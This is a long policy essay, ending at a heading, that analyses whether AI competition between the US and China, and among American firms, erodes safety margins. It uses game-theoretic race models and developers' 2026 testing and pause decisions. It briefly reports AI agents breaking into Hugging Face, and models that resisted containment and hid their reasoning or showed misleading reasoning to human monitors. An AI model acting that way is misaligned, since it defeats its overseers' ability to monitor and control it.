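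A company's claim about China can be true even if the company profits from it. China did announce in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, its models are only months behind, and its armed forces want to use AI. David Edelman, a former White House official, thinks Americans mostly use the race to justify policies they have already chosen, but he also thinks China has a political and economic need to compete that "revolves around a race". The lobbying is therefore a reason to check companies' claims about China. The evidence confirms that the rivalry is close, but not that China has a state program to reach AGI first.

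The belief that countries are in an AI race could itself cause one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the contest for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. The outcome then depends on what each country believes about the other. If Washington keeps announcing that it is racing, Beijing may conclude that it has to race too.

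There is some evidence that American talk of a race affects the debate in China. When the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that it made things harder for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. But this is a single remark, and the clearer Chinese reactions, DeepSeek's fundraising and the chip program, followed an American model and American export controls rather than speeches.

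### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American politicians have misjudged a rival's lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A committee advising President Eisenhower soon warned that Soviet missiles might threaten America's bombers by 1959, and its secret report leaked to the press. In August 1958 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962.

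The Soviet Union had only about four ICBMs in service in 1961. The analysts had based their estimates on what Soviet industry could build, but the first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for better designs. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

The mistaken belief in a missile gap helped start an arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but in February 1961, a few weeks after he took office, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no gap. Satellite photographs helped settle the matter, and by September US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States already had more ICBMs than that, but it continued its buildup, eventually reaching 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and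 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by the early 1970s it had more ICBMs than the United States.

The case for an AI race resembles the Cold War case for a missile gap in some ways. Like Sputnik, DeepSeek's R1 was a real achievement, but people inferred a wider lead from it than it demonstrated. Many American officials infer China's aims from what it might be able to do. Some of the loudest warnings also come from people who would benefit from the response, much as the US Air Force, which would operate the new ICBMs, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army or Navy did.

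But Soviet missiles were hidden, whereas anyone can test a released AI model. Independent testers disagree by only a few months about how far behind China is, which leaves no room for an error as large as the 1958 error about Soviet missiles. China's AI companies are also close competitors today, while the Soviet missile force of 1961 barely existed. A similar mistake is most likely about unreleased models and Beijing's private intentions, which outsiders can't easily see. It could be an overestimate or an underestimate. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came the next month.

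## How a race could reduce safety: the formal models

A developer that believes it is in a race may take fewer precautions, even if the belief is wrong. Researchers have used game theory to work out when this would happen. They specify the competitors, their options and what each outcome is worth to them, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. Researchers can use such a model to prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit real companies or governments.

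### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

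A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, because its AI would work only with that probability. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the value of the leader's success times its probability. The rival therefore stays behind as long as

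s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.4. The leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

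In this model, faster safety work is as good as a longer lead, because capability and safety are measured on the same scale. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping all precautions. If complete precautions took ten months, that lead would be two months. If researchers found a way to do the same work in five months, the same two months would be a lead of 0.4 and would allow twice as much safety.

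### More rivals and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. The average gap between the top two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

More information can also increase the danger. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

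| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about each other gain only a little from dropping a precaution, because doing so probably won't decide the race. Teams that learn they are nearly level gain much more. But a team that knows it is far ahead has less need to drop precautions, which is why full information is safer than private information in the last row. Adding teams can also reduce risk if each knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams then drop precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

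The best team doesn't always win, because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model through a "decisiveness" setting, m, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A team with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. They cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

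Knowing a rival's capabilities is different from knowing whether it has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster. If each also thinks its rival may well be one that never stops, continuing until disaster can be the only equilibrium. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

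The finding that information is dangerous applies to teams that learn they are nearly level in a decisive race, so it is a poor argument against letting rivals check each other's conduct.

### When speed itself is dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes every precaution is safe however fast it works. Some newer models assume instead that fast progress is dangerous because safety research needs time to catch up.

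Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give two firms a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits permanently. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. In the simplest case, the risk above the threshold is a constant rate λ, and there are three possibilities:

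- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain restraint, and they race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)a, keeping pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

For example, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is (1 − g)b wide, so it exists only because a rival's progress hurts a firm. These firms care only about their own profits, so a risk low enough for them to race may still be unacceptable to everyone else.

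Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. American AI companies have used strong models internally before announcing them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model the effect of competition between three AI laboratories. When they race, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

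The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't evidence about the real risk. Gan's breakdown of why the laboratories go too fast is more useful. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk, and the rest arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, competition explains 44%.

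Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, so today's open-weight releases don't meet that condition.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

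### Cheaper compute and safety rules

Developers can use compute to improve safety as well as performance, so cheaper compute doesn't always make a race more dangerous. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the effect depends on how quickly safety improves with compute (α), how quickly performance does (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 but fall by 29% if θ is 2.

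Making compute more expensive for identical developers therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does, so it isn't clear whether frontier AI meets this condition.

Export controls raise the cost of compute mainly for one side. In the model, giving one developer a moderate cost advantage can make the race more dangerous. A large enough advantage makes it safer, because the favored developer can win without neglecting safety. That result assumes the developer wants only to win and wouldn't use the cheaper compute to increase performance beyond what winning requires. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many.

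*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when safety rules help. In its model, an unsafe team works faster than a safe one but has a probability p of losing everything. When the prize is large and can be won soon, and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, teams that are all unsafe earn 1.5(1 − p) times as much per unit of time as they would if all were safe. They would therefore be better off all being safe if p is above a third.

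But a single team still has a strong reason to be unsafe. An unsafe team takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one, and two teams of the same kind split it. If a team meets both kinds equally often, being safe earns it a quarter of the prize on average, while being unsafe earns 1.5 × ¾ × (1 − p), where 1.5 accounts for the unsafe team's extra speed. Being safe earns more only when p is above 78%.

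Rules therefore help when p is between 33% and 78%. Above that range teams are careful anyway, and below it they lose more from the rules than they gain. This calculation counts only the competitors' gains and losses, so it isn't enough to justify deregulation below 33%. Two companies may be better off accepting a 30% chance of losing everything, even if that risk is terrible for the people around them.

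### Testing the assumptions

All these results depend partly on how well the models describe AI development. The three assumptions that matter most are that safety work slows a developer, that a disaster harms everyone equally, and that the race has one winner.

Some precautions take time, such as long tests before a release, but others make a product better. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. If precautions didn't slow development at all, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model would choose complete safety whatever its rival did. The danger in Gan's model would remain, because it comes from rapid progress rather than from laboratories neglecting their usual safety work.

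Customers can also punish a developer that cuts corners. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team earns nothing if buyers find out. Suppose cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast as its safe rival, so it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. If safety costs nothing, cutting corners is more profitable than being safe only while the chance of discovery is below one in six. That threshold rises as safety gets more expensive. If the faster team wins a single prize instead, cutting corners gets it the whole prize rather than half, and the threshold with costless safety is one in two.

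Customers are therefore a weaker check on safety in a true race than in an ordinary market, and they can act as a check only if they notice safety problems in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI customers struggle to judge safety, whereas drug companies face mandatory testing, liability and insurers that favor proven medicines.

The assumption of equal harm can make a race look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and its rival gets the same payoff, 1 − e, as if that team had won safely. In the two-team model, the rival then has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader, so the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ + 1 − e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7. At an enmity of 1, it stays at 0.2. Making developers pay for the harm they cause could therefore help, but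 not if they think losing is as bad as ruin.

Shared harm is a comparatively weak deterrent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that harm falling equally on all competitors can drop out of each one's decision about whether to go first. In the two-team model, shared harm still deters somewhat, because a team can overtake its rival only by making a disaster more likely. Neither model includes harm to people outside the race, which would justify more caution than any competitor would choose.

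The assumption of a single winner matters most when the decision to race is close. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race a value of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and sets the safety level of a country that races at 0.85. A country might have a 50% chance of winning if both sides pause, and 60% if it races alone. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), racing is worth 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51 and pausing 0.50. If the loser keeps half the value (W = 0.5), racing is worth 0.68 and pausing 0.75, so the country should pause out of self-interest, as long as it expects its rival to pause too.

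In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a valuable second place has the same effect as low enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies that model to an agreement to share very large AI profits, which would make losing less bad. But rewarding second place doesn't always stop a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms keep earning profits and there is no finish line, but they still race if the risk is low enough.

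### When a larger lead buys more safety

The formula s = Δ/e seems to support enlarging America's lead over China, but only if both sides know how large the lead is. If each side knows only its own capability, the leader can't base its precautions on the size of its lead.

The most threatening rival limits the leader's safety, and that rival may be in the same country. If enmity can differ between rivals, the same derivation limits the leader's safety to the smallest value of Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, among them. Suppose an American company is 0.05 ahead of a domestic competitor with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one with an enmity of 1. The domestic competitor limits safety to 0.25 and the Chinese one to 0.3, so safety can be at most 0.25. Doubling the lead over the Chinese company would not change this.

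A larger lead can also make the laggard reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each side can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the dangers better. In a simplified case, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while a hasty launch gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 60% chance of losing and a 10% chance of disaster. If the harm to the laggard is e from losing and 1 from disaster, its expected harm is e if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6e if it launches. Launching therefore has the lower expected harm if e is above 0.25.

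In the full model, a laggard gambles if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak, it waits, and a gap is safer than a close race. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern with more than two competitors and when a disaster mainly harms the side that causes it. Chinese developers are only months behind, so their technology is probably good enough to give them a real chance. It is less clear how much Beijing would mind losing, and American talk of permanent dominance could make it mind more.

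Making a technology safer can also lead both sides to take more risks. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither does. Reducing the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore increase the total risk.

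Experiments give some support to the idea that competitors who fall behind become reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and people also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which the safe option moves a player forward by 1 and the unsafe option by 1.5, at the risk of losing all winnings. People playing for small stakes may not behave like governments, but the results show that players can take more risks because of their position in the race, not only because they like risk.

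The effect of a lead on safety also depends on how a team gained it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better research or more chips would raise a team's capability, and the team could use that advantage to take more precautions. Dropping precautions raises a team's score but not its capability. If a government loosens safety rules to get ahead, its developers therefore gain no extra lead to use for safety, because restoring the precautions they dropped would use up the time they had gained.

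## Whether competition has thinned safety margins in practice

To find out whether rivalry makes real developers and governments accept more risk, one has to look at what they have done.

A safety margin gets thinner if developers test for less time, make weaker safety promises or release a risky model sooner, or if governments loosen the law. Showing that competition caused such a change requires evidence linking it to a rival, because companies also cut testing to save money and politicians drop rules for many reasons. The best evidence is a statement by the people who made the decision, although they may blame competitors because that sounds better than admitting that safety work cost too much. It also matters who the rival is, because if OpenAI is hurrying to beat Google, slower AI development in China would not relieve that pressure.

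### Testing time at OpenAI

The clearest case of hurried testing involves two American companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had given its safety staff nine days that May to test a new model, GPT-4o, because executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and it named three rivals, all American: Meta, Google and xAI.

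The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework shortly after these reports. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a technical reason for faster testing. The company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. A program may do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, so the number of days spent testing is an imperfect measure of how much testing was done. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of, and people need time to find the others.

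A more serious gap came to light in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The company had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to competition, and cost is a plausible alternative explanation, since its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

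The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High" capability in biology, for example, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and at "Critical" it must also have them during development.

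Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

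Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Its weak point is the promise about overall risk. Once anyone can download one dangerous model, a second adds less danger, so OpenAI could loosen its safeguards and still conclude that overall risk had barely changed. If every developer reasoned this way, safeguards across the industry would fall toward those of the least careful developer. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit how far it could loosen its safeguards, but it would require very little if the rival had almost none.

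A Chinese release could trigger the clause. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking abilities and weak controls, came close to the case the clause describes. But OpenAI was tightening its own safeguards at around the same time. On September 1, 2026, it gave its Astra model the first Critical rating, for hacking ability, and announced stronger safeguards for the release in *Path to Astra*. The clause weakened OpenAI's commitment on paper, but that is different from releasing a less safe model.

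The same revision of the framework removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI must test for. Fortune described this as making it voluntary, rather than mandatory, to test whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI's reason, which did not involve rivals, was that the framework should cover only harms that are severe, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It left persuasion to other policies, such as its limits on using its tools in political campaigns.

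### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has blamed competition for a weaker commitment more openly than any other developer. In 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

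The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

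This explanation covers any competitor, American or Chinese. Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company weakened its promise because of pressure it expected, not because a particular rival had overtaken it.

The old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Many people still believed the promise was binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told them it was binding more than a dozen times.

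The larger change in 2026 was that Anthropic now starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it would start with strict protections and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Williams and Freund stress that the company kept all the protections it already had, so the change affects only future models.

One of those future protections is security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic used to promise it for more capable models, but now only recommends that the whole industry adopt it. Cost and difficulty explain this change better than rivalry with China does. A company concerned mainly with China would give up this protection last, because a country that steals an American model's weights immediately catches up with that model. Holden Karnofsky, who led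 the policy's rewrite, has emphasized how much work the existing protections took and considers the very highest level of security impossible at present.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to be less than honest about whether a model had reached a danger threshold, because declaring that it had would mean paying for expensive protections or even pausing. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company wouldn't honor. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

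Under the current policy, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
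- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The second commitment would not apply if, for example, a single Chinese laboratory published nothing about its safeguards. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

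In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi judged that blaming competitive pressure for Anthropic's policy change is an oversimplification but isn't wrong. That seems fair, because competition explains why Anthropic no longer wants to be the only company bound by a promise to pause, while cost, technical difficulty and the old policy's perverse incentives explain much of the rest.

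### Fears among staff, and models held back

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

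This is evidence that safety margins inside the companies are thin, although the sources are anonymous. It is weaker evidence about competition with China, because the employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They were also describing a release that had not happened. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

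Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and no safety incident prompted it.

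*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By these figures, the pause would use up a larger share of a company's lead over its American rivals than of its lead over China. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

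OpenAI slowed down in August, but only after its agents had broken into another company. It could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

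Earlier in the year Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected users, and Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. In each of these cases a developer gave up time or sales while its rivals kept working, so caution is still possible under competition. But outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts of how long the delays lasted, and can't tell how soon the models would otherwise have been ready.

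Caution can also bring a company some commercial benefit. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that rivals took more interest in a practice after losing candidates over it. Amodei calls this a race to the top, but also describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real".

### Rules and testing in China

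China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, more than two months before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Yet American opponents of regulation often suggest that China leaves its developers alone. Defending President Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order, David Sacks said it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as Transformer reports.

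Under the Chinese rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. Since September 2025 companies must also label AI-generated content. Biden's order was milder in that it required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but not to get permission before a release.

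The Chinese tests mostly check what a model says, looking for content such as political subversion and discrimination. They do much less to check whether it can hack a network, help build a biological weapon or escape human control. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore satisfy the regulator and still publish the weights of a model that is dangerous in these other ways.

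Chinese developers have published less about such dangers than the leading American ones. Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K3, for example, included no hacking tests. Z.ai promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks, but at the end of 2025 the evaluation organization METR counted 12 companies with such frameworks, none of them Chinese. Some of the most detailed Chinese testing came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published results on hacking, biological risks and loss of control in 2025.

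Competition may discourage Chinese companies from doing more safety testing, but so may a shortage of computing power and the lack of any law requiring such tests. Their record is also poor evidence that competition has reduced testing, since most of them never published such tests.

### Competition as a reason for looser law

American and European politicians have often cited competition when proposing to loosen AI rules, but the resulting legal changes have been smaller than their rhetoric suggested.

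| Measure | Competitive argument | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The US is "in a race to achieve global dominance" | A policy document, which changed no law by itself |
| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The US is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" | Federal agencies can sue states and withhold some funds, but the order repeals no state law |
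| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Opponents of a stricter earlier bill said it would "let China take the lead on AI" | In force since January 2026 |
| EU "digital omnibus", proposed November 2025 | Rigid rules hold European companies back | Parts of the AI Act delayed, but not the main duties for general-purpose models |

The federal government's most direct step was to revoke Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended the duty to report safety tests. Party politics explains this better than China's progress does, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024.

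The Action Plan then called for discouraging state AI regulations. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1, in July 2025, to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so fear of China had clearly not persuaded senators that states should stop regulating. President Trump tried again in December with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, however, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, within days. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

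California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after a lobbying campaign that invoked China, but his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how risky their use was. A year later he signed a very different bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

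SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company can weaken its safety framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and justifies the change. California therefore has a thinner safety margin than SB 1047 would have created. Competition was one argument for that outcome, and uncertainty was another. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for the dangers, so a detailed law might have missed the real ones. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory testing.

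Much of the talk about China in these debates came from companies that would save money under looser rules. Transformer reports that a group funded by Meta ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and that its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The argument predates the current rivalry over language models. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

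Europe was competing with the US as well as China. When the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that layers of rigid rules were holding back European companies, especially small ones. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The EU has since delayed and loosened parts of the act. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

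The delay weakens protection for job applicants and borrowers more than it weakens control of frontier models. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the omnibus left the main ones in place. OpenAI now has a separate document for legal duties of this kind, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the AI Act.

### How much competition explains

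China's progress does not seem to have directly thinned American safety margins in 2026, when the effect should have been greatest. Chinese models were only months behind, and one of them had made advanced hacking abilities available to anyone, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. The Trump administration also moved toward more oversight, with an executive order that gave the government a larger role in AI and a White House accord that, as Amodei describes it, favored placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. The new models' abilities and the Hugging Face break-in seem to have influenced these decisions more than the size of the American lead over China did.

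There is a stronger case that rivalry between American companies has thinned safety margins. It is the reported reason for GPT-4o's nine days of testing and for the shorter test periods of 2025, and a large part of why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But rivalry has this effect partly because no law holds all the companies to the same standard. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. By that reasoning, a binding rule for every developer would remove much of the pressure on safety margins even if the companies competed as hard as before.

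China affects safety margins mostly indirectly, by giving lobbyists an argument against rules and by limiting how long American developers are willing to wait. Amodei accepts a delay of weeks but rejects stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The public record probably understates the effect of commercial pressure. Companies announce pauses but have little reason to announce skipped tests. OpenAI's reportedly shorter test periods became public only because people with inside knowledge spoke to journalists.

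## The argument that democracies should go faster

Amodei and President Trump both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about the pace. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expected winning to help with the technology's risks.

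### The case for a democratic lead

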